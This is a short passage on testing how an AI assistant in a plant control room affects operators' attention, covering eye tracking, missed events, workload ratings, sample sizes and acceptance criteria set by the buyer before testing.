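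Testers should record eye movements, missed events and workload ratings together. Eye tracking shows what the assistant takes attention from. The longest gap between glances at an important reading can be more revealing than the total time spent on it, since looking away from an altimeter for 90 seconds at once is more dangerous than looking away thirty times for three seconds each. Missed events show whether the lost attention mattered, and some of the events tested should be unrelated to the assistant's current message. Workload ratings show how much effort the operators felt they were making. Vogl and colleagues used a light and a tone to ask for a rating every 30 seconds, which added about 20 interruptions to each session. A questionnaire afterwards depends more on memory but doesn't interrupt the task.

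Finding enough operators is likely to be the biggest obstacle. A test with one surprise per person needs about 80 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in missed events from 20% to 40%. Few plants have that many licensed operators. Testers can get more data from each person by using many different events, but the later ones will be less surprising. They could also pool results across sites that use the same assistant.

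Before the test starts, the buyer should decide how many extra missed events at peak demand would rule the assistant out. Finding no statistically significant increase in missed events is too weak a standard, because a small test can easily fail to detect a serious problem. The buyer should also repeat at least part of the test when the supplier replaces the language model, since the new one may write longer messages or make different mistakes.
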